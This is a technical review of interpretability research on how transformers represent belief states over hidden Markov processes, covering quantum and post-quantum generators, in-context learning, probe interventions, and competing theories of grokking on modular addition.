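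The theory doesn't specify which layer should contain the geometry either. The last layer needs only the next-token forecast, so it may merge beliefs that give the same forecast. Earlier layers may each hold part of the belief. Beliefs over N hidden states generally need N − 1 dimensions. Shai and colleagues expect natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, in which case a language model could hold the geometry only in some compressed form, which the theory has yet to specify.

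### Quantum and post-quantum generators

Many different hidden Markov models can produce the same process, and some processes need infinitely many hidden states, so it isn't obvious which belief geometry a network should contain. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) answer this in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* by widening the class of generators. They keep the formula ηTₓT_y…1 for the probability of a sequence but allow the vector and matrices to contain negative numbers, as long as no sequence gets a negative probability. The vector η then need not be a list of probabilities for hidden states, but it still determines the probability of every future.

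For example, suppose a process emits 0s and 1s, and the chance of at least k zeros after each 1 is

2^(−k) (2 + cos k)/3,

with k in radians. Three numbers are enough to track this process, namely 2^(−k), 2^(−k) cos k and 2^(−k) sin k. Each further 0 halves all three and rotates the last two by one radian, which a fixed matrix can do if it may contain a negative entry. Each 1 resets them. A finite hidden Markov model can sustain such a wave only if it repeats exactly after a whole number of tokens, and this one never does. Such a model could approximate the process, but to match it exactly it would need infinitely many states.

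Some of these generators are quantum systems. Measuring a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, produces a sequence of tokens if the measurements are repeated in a suitable way. The qubit's state corresponds to a point in a ball. Every point on the ball's surface is a state of certainty, whereas in a triangle of classical beliefs only the three corners are. Riechers and colleagues call some other generators post-quantum. Beliefs about these lie in other convex shapes, and the generators correspond to no known physics.

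| Process | Smallest kind of exact finite generator | Belief geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Hidden Markov model with three states | Fractal in a triangle |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | Part of a flat slice through a ball |
| Moon | Post-quantum, with three dimensions | Curved bands in the shape of a moon |

No finite hidden Markov model can generate the Bloch Walk process, and no finite quantum system can generate the Moon process. The tokens are still ordinary symbols and the network's activations are ordinary numbers, so neither the data nor the network is physically quantum. Because activations can be negative, the network can store and update the state vectors of both processes.

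The revised prediction is that a network will linearly represent beliefs over the generator with the fewest dimensions. The smallest vector that determines all futures is a linear function of the beliefs over any larger generator of the same process, so a network that linearly represented the infinitely many classical beliefs for Bloch Walk would also linearly represent those for the qubit generator. It is harder to explain why a network would discard everything else, and the mathematics of prediction doesn't require it to.

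### Learning from context

Language models often do better at a task after seeing a few examples of it in their prompt, even though their weights don't change. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that some of this in-context learning is inevitable in a well-trained model. Their argument doesn't depend on where or how the model stores beliefs.

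The expected loss on a sequence is the sum of the expected losses at each position. The loss at position ℓ can't be lower than hₗ, the average uncertainty about the token at that position given all the earlier ones, so a network with the lowest possible total loss must reach hₗ at every position. If the statistics of the source don't change over time, hₗ can't rise with ℓ, because extra context never increases average uncertainty. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts later tokens at least as well as earlier ones on average, and better where the extra context is informative.

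For the process that emits 0, then 1, then a coin flip, the minimum loss is 1 bit at the first position, 0.918 at the second, 0.667 at the third and 0.333 from the fourth onwards. The amounts by which the first three losses exceed 0.333 bits add up to 1.58 bits, the information needed to find one's place in the cycle. For this process, that total equals the statistical complexity.

Text offers more to learn from context because it comes from many sources. A document might be a legal judgment or computer code, and a reader has to work out which to predict it well. Statisticians call such a mixture non-ergodic, meaning that one sequence, however long, doesn't show the statistics of the whole collection. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, help identify the source. In an example from Riechers and colleagues, half the training sequences mention Mr. Dursley and half Mr. Wonka, so the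 first name to appear determines what should follow every later "Mr.".

They also analyse sequences of flips from one of N coins, whose chances of heads are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. As N grows, the average loss above the floor after ℓ flips approaches 1/(2ℓ) nats for large ℓ, so doubling the context length halves it. This is the λ/n law from singular learning theory, with flips in the context taking the place of training examples. Here λ is 1/2 because the model is regular and has one parameter, the coin's bias.

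The guarantee holds on average over all the coins, not for each coin. If the sequence comes from a fair coin and N is very large, the network's expected loss is 1 bit for the first flip, about 1.09 for the second and 1.10 for the third. The loss rises because the early flips make a biased coin look more likely, and it falls back towards 1 bit as more flips arrive. A network trained only on the fair coin wouldn't have this extra loss. How well a model learns a task from context therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

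The argument shows that in-context learning must occur if training reaches a low enough loss on the source, but it doesn't explain how training reaches that loss. It also doesn't cover prompts unlike the training data. The process in the example can never emit 000, so after three zeros the update rule divides zero by zero and the theory assigns no belief, but a network will still produce a forecast. Simplex (2025) expects behaviour on such inputs to depend on the architecture as well as the data.

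### Does this explain generalisation?

In this account, a network that generalises has learned to track the belief states of the source, which do not depend on the sequences sampled for training. The example process can produce 3 × 2²⁰, or about 3.1 million, different sequences of 60 tokens. A network that tracks the seven belief states predicts all of them equally well, even if it was trained on only 1,000.

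But this doesn't explain why an overparameterised network would learn to track them. On each of those 1,000 sequences, a perfect belief tracker has an expected total loss of 21.6 bits, mostly from the 20 coin flips, which no one can predict in a new sequence. A network could instead memorise the sequences and give each a probability of 1/1,000, for a total loss of only about 10 bits on each. The training loss therefore favours memorisation, as it did for the random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But the memorising network would have infinite loss on almost every new sequence, because it gives zero probability to any sequence it hasn't memorised.

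Computational mechanics can describe the memorising network just as well. The list of 1,000 training sequences is itself a source, and the network's belief is a probability distribution over which sequence it is reading. The theory gives the right internal structure for either source but doesn't predict which one the network will model. Its theorems take the true probabilities as given, and estimating them from limited data is a separate problem. Critics have raised this problem with the field's early papers, which Crutchfield says newer methods have largely superseded.

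If a network trained on an unlimited supply of fresh sequences, memorising them would give it no advantage, because no sequence would be likely to recur. The puzzle of why overparameterised networks generalise would also disappear, because it concerns training on limited data.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai hypothesise that networks don't merely memorise. They suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards the smallest sufficient representation, but they don't derive this bias. Statistical complexity measures how much information about earlier inputs a predictor must store, whereas the learning coefficient depends on how many of a network's parameters must be set precisely. Low statistical complexity may well go with a low learning coefficient, but nobody has proved that it does.

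Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers show that the data source alone doesn't determine which belief update a network learns. If each vector on the training list counts as a separate source, the memorising solution is exactly the belief update for the mixture of those sources. But the networks trained on long lists settled on ridge regression, which is the right update for an unlimited supply of vectors. They generalised to new vectors because they had learned the belief update for a broader source than the one that produced their data.

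## Do trained transformers contain the predicted belief geometry?

Small transformers trained on simple hidden Markov models contain the predicted geometry, and a linear map can recover it from their activations. This may not be surprising for two of the processes that researchers use most, because their next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so a network that predicts well must hold something close to it. Stronger evidence comes from a process whose next-token probabilities don't determine the belief, and from experiments that change a network's beliefs and observe the effect on its predictions.

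### How three states produce a fractal

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, labelled A, B and C. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the token that matches its new state 85% of the time and each of the other tokens 7.5% of the time. The update rule from the previous section gives an observer the following beliefs.

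| Tokens seen | Probability of state A | Probability of state B | Probability of state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each token moves every possible belief into a smaller triangle, which produces the fractal described in the previous section. The triangle for A has corners at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593), and B and C have their own triangles. The latest token determines which of three triangles contains the belief, the last two tokens determine which of nine smaller ones, and the last ten determine which of 59,049. Fractals like this are common when tokens give uncertain evidence about the hidden state.

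### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of ten Mess3 tokens. It had one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They then gave it every possible sequence, recorded the residual stream after the last layer and calculated the correct belief for each context. They used linear regression to map the activations as closely as possible to the correct beliefs. Plotting the mapped activations for every context produced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02.

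The regression is unlikely to have found a pattern that isn't there, because it has 64 inputs and only 195 adjustable parameters, while there are 88,572 different contexts of up to ten tokens. When fitted to a random 20% of the data, it did about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the regression put every context near the centre of the triangle. The geometry also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's loss on new sequences fell.

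The fractal makes the result look more remarkable than it is. The regression recovers three probabilities, and the fractal is what the correct probabilities look like when plotted for every context. Any network that holds accurate probabilities in linear form will produce it, so its fine detail shows how accurate the probabilities are but isn't evidence of further structure.

### When the next token doesn't reveal the belief

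In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. The network has to produce these next-token probabilities anyway, and the belief is a linear function of them, so a regression that finds either the probabilities or the belief will also find the other.

This doesn't quite make the result automatic, because the transformer's final step uses logarithms of the probabilities. For example, a linear map from those logarithms to the belief can be correct at the centre and corners of the triangle, but after A and then B it gives state C a probability of −0.03 instead of 0.05. Accurate prediction therefore guarantees only a somewhat distorted fractal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ready-made language models on the output of several such processes.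 Mess3 was the only process for which the models' activations gave no better estimate of the belief than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms.

Shai and colleagues' other process, RRXOR, doesn't have this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. For example, both random bits have a 50% chance of being 0, but only the second is followed by a token the observer can predict with certainty.

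No single layer of the RRXOR network contained the belief geometry, but linear regression recovered it when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Distances between the beliefs that theory predicts explained 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token forecasts explained 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token forecast.

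This is better evidence for the theory than the fractal, although the regression could overfit more easily. RRXOR allows only about 1,050 different contexts of up to ten tokens, and the regression uses 256 activations from four layers for each. With that many inputs, a regression would explain about a quarter of the variance even in random targets. The actual fit seems much too good for overfitting to explain, but Shai and colleagues describe shuffling and cross-validation only for Mess3.

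### How attention builds a belief

Finding a belief in the activations doesn't show how the network calculated it. Bayesian updating calculates each belief from the one before, whereas an attention layer adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what Bayesian updating becomes under this restriction. The attention layer can start from the belief without any context, π, and add the correction that each token would justify if it were the only one seen:

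π + Σₛ [Pr(current state | token at position s) − π].

In Mess3, older tokens matter less. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction from a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The next table shows the probability of state A when x = 0.15 and each state emits its own token 60% of the time.

| Tokens seen | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief |
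|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| A long run of As | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The sum gives too much weight to repeated tokens because it counts each one as new evidence. Across all contexts, the sums form a different fractal from the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers and found this fractal after the attention step. The attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens the sequence contained. The vectors that attention added up pointed towards the three corners of the belief triangle. The feed-forward layer then transformed the fractal into that of the exact beliefs.

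The theory also predicted that a single attention head would be unable to calculate the sum when x is above 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. For example, if x = 0.5, the process always leaves its current state, so an A now makes state A less likely at the next step. The corrections must then alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Two heads could calculate the sum if one added the positive corrections and the other subtracted the rest. In the experiments, transformers with one head made worse predictions and had an incomplete geometry, while those with two heads learned the predicted solution.

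This prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit because the team derived it from the process and the architecture, and it could easily have been wrong. However, the altered fractal matched the formula closely only when each state emitted its own token between 20% and 60% of the time. For Shai and colleagues' version of Mess3, which lies outside this range, the formula gives a "probability" of 1.29 after two As, so a network could hardly use it unchanged. At the first two positions in a sequence, the token vectors pointed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Piotrowski and colleagues also don't explain how the feed-forward layer corrects the fractal.

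### Quantum and post-quantum processes

Soon after the first experiment, Keenan Pepper found belief geometry in recurrent networks, in a project for a research sprint that Simplex co-hosted. Riechers and colleagues then tested transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. Bloch Walk and Moon are the processes from the previous section that no finite hidden Markov model can generate exactly.

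All the architectures learned geometries close to the predictions. For transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), the angles between the recovered beliefs matched the predicted angles with an R² of 0.99 or more for all three processes. Randomly initialised networks gave poor fits. On Bloch Walk, the error in the recovered geometry fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 passes of training.

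Riechers and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned an ordinary hidden Markov model that approximates each process using only the last three tokens. The angles between that model's beliefs matched the activations much less well, with an R² of 0.42 to 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. But this model is a weak baseline, because it treats any two contexts whose last three tokens differ as completely distinct, even if they give nearly the same forecasts.

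For Bloch Walk, accurate prediction alone would have produced the geometry. The beliefs lie in a disc, with coordinates u and v between −1 and 1. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the probabilities of the four tokens are 0.25 + 0.069u, 0.25 − 0.069u, 0.25 + 0.069v and 0.25 − 0.069v. The difference between the logarithms of the first two is proportional to u to within 3%, and likewise for the other two and v. A network that outputs the right probabilities must therefore hold both coordinates, in almost linear form, just before its output. This applies to any architecture whose output step is a linear map followed by a softmax, so the agreement between architectures is less informative than it seems.

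### Tracking several processes at once

Real data usually reflect many things that change at the same time. If five processes each have three hidden states, together they have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief over all of them needs 242 dimensions. An observer could instead keep a separate two-dimensional belief about each process, for a total of ten dimensions. This loses no information if the processes are independent, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

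In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these geometries a transformer learns. They ran three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, for a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the training data showed that a token stood for five outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. The separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions to reach that level, and the joint belief would need 135. The result was similar in a network with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had ample room for the joint belief.

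The transformers also represented beliefs about different processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. The team checked this by varying the output of one process at a time while holding the others fixed. The activations for the five processes needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they overlapped only slightly. Transformers also kept separate beliefs when the processes influenced one another in a chain, as long as the observed tokens gave enough information to update each belief separately. Narrow recurrent networks resembled the transformers, but in wider ones the variance spread over more dimensions.

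The output step may explain much of this. A token's probability is the product of five factors, one for each process, so its logarithm is the sum of five terms. These terms need two dimensions for each of the three Mess3 processes and at most three for each of the two Bloch Walk processes. A network could therefore give perfect next-token forecasts with only 12 dimensions in its last layer. A joint belief would have needed more dimensions and been less convenient for the output step.

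In a second experiment, the team replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five processes, so keeping a separate belief about each process loses some of the information needed for the best forecasts. At every noise level, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there at low noise, but at higher noise they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

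The team concludes that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate beliefs. The results support such a preference only early in training, since the networks lost the simpler geometry when doing so reduced the loss enough. The output step could again contribute to this preference, because separate beliefs provide a good first approximation in few dimensions.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to processes that respond to each other's output. It proved that an observer who sees everything the processes emit can still track a separate belief for each, if the beliefs start out independent. In one experiment, between two and five Mess3-based processes passed messages around a ring. With three or more processes, the number of dimensions in the trained transformer was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs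 would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance for three, four and five processes.

Hiding part of the data should make the geometry larger, since the observer can no longer update each belief separately. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with another pair of processes, for which the exact beliefs need 8 dimensions if the observer sees both outputs and about 22 if one is hidden. In transformers that saw both outputs, it took 16 dimensions on average to capture 95% of the variance, compared with 27 in those that saw only one. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons, but the dimension counts don't match the theory closely. The team also isn't fully independent of Simplex, as two of the team's members worked on the paper about factored representations.

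### Does the network use its beliefs?

A linear probe, a regression like the ones above, can find information that a network never uses. Suppose one activation holds a slightly noisy copy of a belief and determines the network's forecast, while another holds a cleaner copy, a thousand times smaller, that the network doesn't use. Ordinary regression will read the belief mainly from the small copy by giving it a very large weight. The probe will be accurate, but changing the activation it mainly relies on won't change the forecast. Penalising large weights would push the probe towards the copy the network uses.

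Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether their network used its current beliefs to compute updated ones. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests the probe directions by intervening on their trained Mess3 network. Mess3 is suitable because we can calculate exactly what the network should predict after any change of belief. The paper's main claim is that probes without regularisation favour directions that don't have the expected effect when researchers intervene on them. The original experiment used such a probe, so its good fit doesn't establish that the network reads its beliefs from the directions the probe found.

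Ehrlich and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a network does use such directions. They trained a transformer on two processes that respond to each other, and linear probes recovered the belief about each with an R² of at least 0.992. They then took the belief about one process from a different sequence and inserted it where the probe had found that belief in the residual stream. If the network used the belief, its forecast should change to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. The intervention closed about 98% of the gap between the original forecast and that target. When they inserted a mixture of the old and new beliefs, the forecasts fell in between.

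This shows that the network's forecasts depend on those parts of the residual stream, and that the intervention can change one belief while keeping the other. However, the test measured only the next-token forecast, so it doesn't show that the network uses the inserted belief to calculate its later beliefs, which a full account of belief updating would require. Ehrlich and colleagues also report that the method could not steer the network effectively for some other processes.

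*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims about hidden states in transformers. Researchers must use the states they claim to have found to predict how the network moves between them on new data, show that changing a state has the specific effect expected of it, and compare the trained network with an untrained one. Piotrowski and colleagues meet part of this standard in a different way, by tracing how the weights produce the beliefs, but they don't intervene on those beliefs.

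### Is this a discovery about learning?

These results don't show how often the theory would succeed on processes chosen at random, because researchers chose all the processes knowing their exact beliefs. The processes in the first experiment also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Mess3's symmetry makes its mathematics unusually simple. Mess3's fractal is still a useful test, since a network is unlikely to match such a complicated prediction by accident. The theory also did well on RRXOR, which has no fractal.

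A further objection is that low loss forces a network to contain the belief geometry, in which case we learn nothing new about how networks learn by finding it. For Bloch Walk, arithmetic alone makes this nearly true. For Mess3, low loss explains much of the result but not the exact linear form. For RRXOR, low loss doesn't explain the linear form, because the hand-built transformer from the previous section predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training produced a linear solution when others were available, and no one has derived why.

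If the theory is meant to predict what good predictors have in common, a result that follows from low loss can reasonably count as a success for it as an account of structure. The theory doesn't help to explain generalisation, though, because it takes the low loss for granted. The noise experiment is more relevant to learning, since it concerns networks that had not yet reached their lowest loss. It suggests that training finds small sets of separate beliefs first, even when a larger geometry would predict better.

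The first experiment could not have tested whether the network generalised to new sequences. Shai and colleagues trained it on at least 64 million sequences, but Mess3 has only 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens, so on average the network saw each one about a thousand times. The experiment with five processes was a better test because it used sequences of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 432. That allows about 10²¹ sequences, far more than any network could see in training. To find out whether a network still learns to track beliefs when memorising would lower its training loss further, researchers would have to train it repeatedly on a small, fixed set of sequences.

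## How does each theory account for delayed generalisation?

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. It is a useful test for the three theories because the same network, trained on the same data, memorises first and generalises later. Each theory helps describe how the memorising and generalising solutions differ, but nobody can yet use any of them to calculate when a network will start to generalise.

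### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The team trained it on about 3,830 pairs, 30% of the 113² (12,769) possible, and tested it on the rest. The network had one layer and about 226,000 parameters, and the training answers contain only about 26,000 bits, so it had ample room to memorise them.

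Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

By then, the network was doing addition by rotation. It placed each number a on several circles, at the angle w_k·a on each, where w_k = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The attention and feed-forward layers combined the angles using the identity

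cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

where α and β are the angles of the two numbers on a circle, and the matching one for the sine. The output weights then gave each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of the terms cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, since the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

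Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. The output weights use ten directions in the feed-forward activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing everything else from the activations halved the loss, while removing only those directions raised it to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later tested the account against formal criteria. It passed, although the version of the test used does not fully capture the model's behaviour. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with different settings can solve the task using different circuits.

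### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They calculated the loss using only those frequencies to measure how well the circuit works by itself. They also calculated the training loss with those frequencies removed to measure how well the network does without the circuit.

| Epochs | Loss using only the circuit | Training loss without the circuit | Test loss |
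|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first period, the network memorised the training pairs. In the second, it came to rely on the circuit, but the memorised answers still interfered with its predictions on new pairs. Test loss dropped only when the network lost these answers, so the sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual change.

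Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, moves the network from memorisation to the generalising circuit, because the circuit fits the data with smaller weights. Grokking took much longer with weaker weight decay and did not occur without regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. But their measurements depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and they could not predict when test loss would drop.

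### Does the learning coefficient fall first?

Singular learning theory gives a different reason for favouring the circuit. If the circuit has a lower LLC than memorisation at the same training loss, a Bayesian learner will give it more posterior weight. Grokking would then be a move from the memorising solution to the generalising one.

Cullen and colleagues, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, looked for this move in networks that add modulo 53. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. The team trained on 40% of the pairs with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC throughout, using only the training data. On average, the LLC rose to a peak before test accuracy jumped, fell as accuracy rose, and kept falling after accuracy levelled off.

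Other quantities also changed early. Like the LLC, total curvature (the trace of the Hessian) peaked before the jump and fell during it, and the two differed only afterwards, when curvature began to rise. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of the squared weights, which is much easier to calculate than the LLC, started to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss did. The LLC estimates also varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so only comparisons at fixed settings are informative.

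Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of each kind of solution in terms of the modulus p and the number of hidden units K.

| Solution | Formula | Value for p = 53 and K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Between p(2p−1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising | K(3p−1)/2 | 80,896 |

These values give the generalising solution the higher LLC, whereas the theory's account requires it to have the lower one. The two formulas are not directly comparable, though, because the memorising formula assumes that the hidden units keep their random starting weights and counts only the output weights, while the generalising formula counts both hidden and output weights. The paper also warns that a trained network may have a lower LLC than the generalising formula gives. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking therefore comes from the measured curves, not from the derivation.

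The LLC of the finished networks rose linearly with p and with K, as the second formula predicts. But a regular model would have shown the same trend, because its LLC is half the parameter count, here 3pK/2. This result is therefore a weak test of singular learning theory.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on the same task, and 168 of them grokked. The study estimated the LLC only once before and once after grokking in each network, so it cannot show whether the LLC falls before or after test error does.

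### Why a preference does not give a date

In the free energy formula, a solution's free energy depends on its training loss, its LLC and the number of examples, but not on how long training has lasted. If the circuit has the lower free energy at epoch 10,000, it already had the lower free energy at epoch 100, before the network had learned it.

Similarly, in chemistry, graphite has a lower free energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamonds do not turn into graphite on any human timescale because the atoms would first have to pass through arrangements with a much higher free energy. By the Arrhenius law, raising this free-energy barrier by five units of thermal energy makes the wait about 150 times longer, even if the starting and final states stay the same.

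Lakkapragada used this law to predict how long grokking takes, but replaced the barrier with the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising states, because no principled method exists for estimating the barrier. Among the 168 networks, the logarithm of the delay was only weakly related to this difference. The direction of the relationship is also hard to interpret, because Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support for the hypothesis, but the formula as written implies a positive one. A second experiment, on the toy model of superposition, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

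A barrier may not explain the delay in Nanda and colleagues' network. They used every training pair at every step, so no random noise from small batches could carry the network over a barrier. Their measurements show the circuit growing steadily while the training loss stayed low. Weight decay strongly affected the delay but has little role in the Bayesian account. It corresponds roughly to a choice of prior, and the prior affects only the bounded remainder in the free energy formula.

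Theories of gradient descent can better explain the timing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks acquire their frequencies during training, and uses this to explain the whole course of grokking. It attributes the outcome to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some features an advantage. Other work proves that, for weights of a given size, the circular solution maximises the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. This gives a reason for training to favour the circuit that does not depend on a posterior.

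### Counting the bits

ARC doesn't try to explain why training moves from one solution to another, but its methods can be used to describe what has changed. A full table of answers has 12,769 entries at about 6.8 bits (log₂ 113) each, or about 87,000 bits in total. Alternatively, one can state the rule and list the pairs on which the network breaks it. Each exception takes about 20 bits, roughly 14 to identify the pair and 7 to give the network's answer. The figures in the table below are illustrative, not measured, and assume that the rule itself takes 100 bits.

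| Network | Full table of answers | Rule plus exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the training pairs, guesses on the others | 87,000 bits | 181,000 bits |
| Wrong on 100 pairs | 87,000 bits | 2,100 bits |
| Always right | 87,000 bits | 100 bits |

The rule is a misleading description of the memorising network, whose outputs differ from it on nearly every new pair. After grokking, the rule describes the network well and is hundreds of times shorter than the table.

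Surprise accounting, ARC's score for explanations, would require more, because the rule doesn't describe the network's weights. Specifying five of the 56 possible frequencies takes about 22 bits. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 feed-forward units each respond mainly to one frequency, and recording which frequency each unit uses takes about 1,000 bits more. An explanation would also have to include the units' strengths and phases, and some description of the other 79 units. It could still be far shorter than 87,000 bits, but these figures aren't enough to determine its length.

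The illustration also suggests why the amount of data matters. Memorising takes another 6.8 bits for every training pair, whereas the circuit's description stays the same length. If the circuit took 10,000 bits to describe, it would be the shorter option for any training set of more than about 1,500 pairs. This fits the finding that the delay disappears with enough data, but we can't tell from description length how quickly gradient descent will find the circuit.

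### Compact proofs

The tested work closest to ARC's approach tries to prove how well networks perform. One can always prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input. A compact proof uses knowledge of the network's structure to reach a guarantee in fewer steps. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, constructed such proofs for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. The more they understood about a network, the shorter they could make the proof. Their main obstacle was that many small errors with no known structure added up.

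*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to addition modulo 59, using transformers with fixed attention. These networks average the positions of the two numbers on each circle. The direction of the average is either half the sum of their angles or half a turn away from that, so the feed-forward layer has to double the angle. Nanda and colleagues had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it performs the calculation.

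Yip and colleagues found that each feed-forward unit has its own phase φ on the way in and almost exactly 2φ on the way out. If the phases are evenly spread, adding up the units approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs over a full turn and k now includes the factor 2π/59. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs for candidate answer c.

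Yip and colleagues used this to prove an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs. For the four frequencies of their main network, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct output, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. A limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits are too loose to guarantee correct answers, and they cover only the feed-forward layer. The pattern, in which every unit has the same main frequency on the way in and out, held in 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

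The gap between the guaranteed and actual errors illustrates why ARC prefers estimates to proofs. A proof has to cover the case where all the errors push the result in the same direction. If 128 units each made an error of the same size, the worst total would be 128 times that size, but the typical total would be about 11 times that size if the signs were random. ARC's presumption of independence would allow the smaller figure, and Gross and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation as future work.

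### The geometry that computational mechanics predicts

The belief-state experiments by Simplex and others used hidden Markov models. There may be no published test on modular addition, but the theory's prediction for it is easy to work out.

Once both numbers are known, only their sum modulo 113 matters for the answer. The 12,769 pairs therefore fall into 113 causal states of 113 pairs each. An observer who has seen both numbers knows the state, so each belief state gives probability 1 to one sum. These 113 belief states span 112 dimensions. Using a post-quantum generator doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, because none of the 113 forecasts is a mixture of the others. Splitting the belief into independent parts doesn't reduce it either, because 113 is prime.

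A linear map could recover these beliefs from the network's activations only if the activations spanned at least 112 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues' circuit uses ten. The predicted geometry consists of 56 circles, one for each possible frequency, and the network uses only five of them. The best linear map from those five circles would explain only 10/112, or about 9%, of the variance in the beliefs. The network still predicts almost perfectly because its final step exponentiates the scores, which turns a clearly higher score for the right answer into a probability close to 1.

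This isn't quite a refutation, because the residual stream has 128 dimensions and could contain faint versions of the missing circles. But the network doesn't need them, since its loss fell when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the ten directions from the feed-forward activations.

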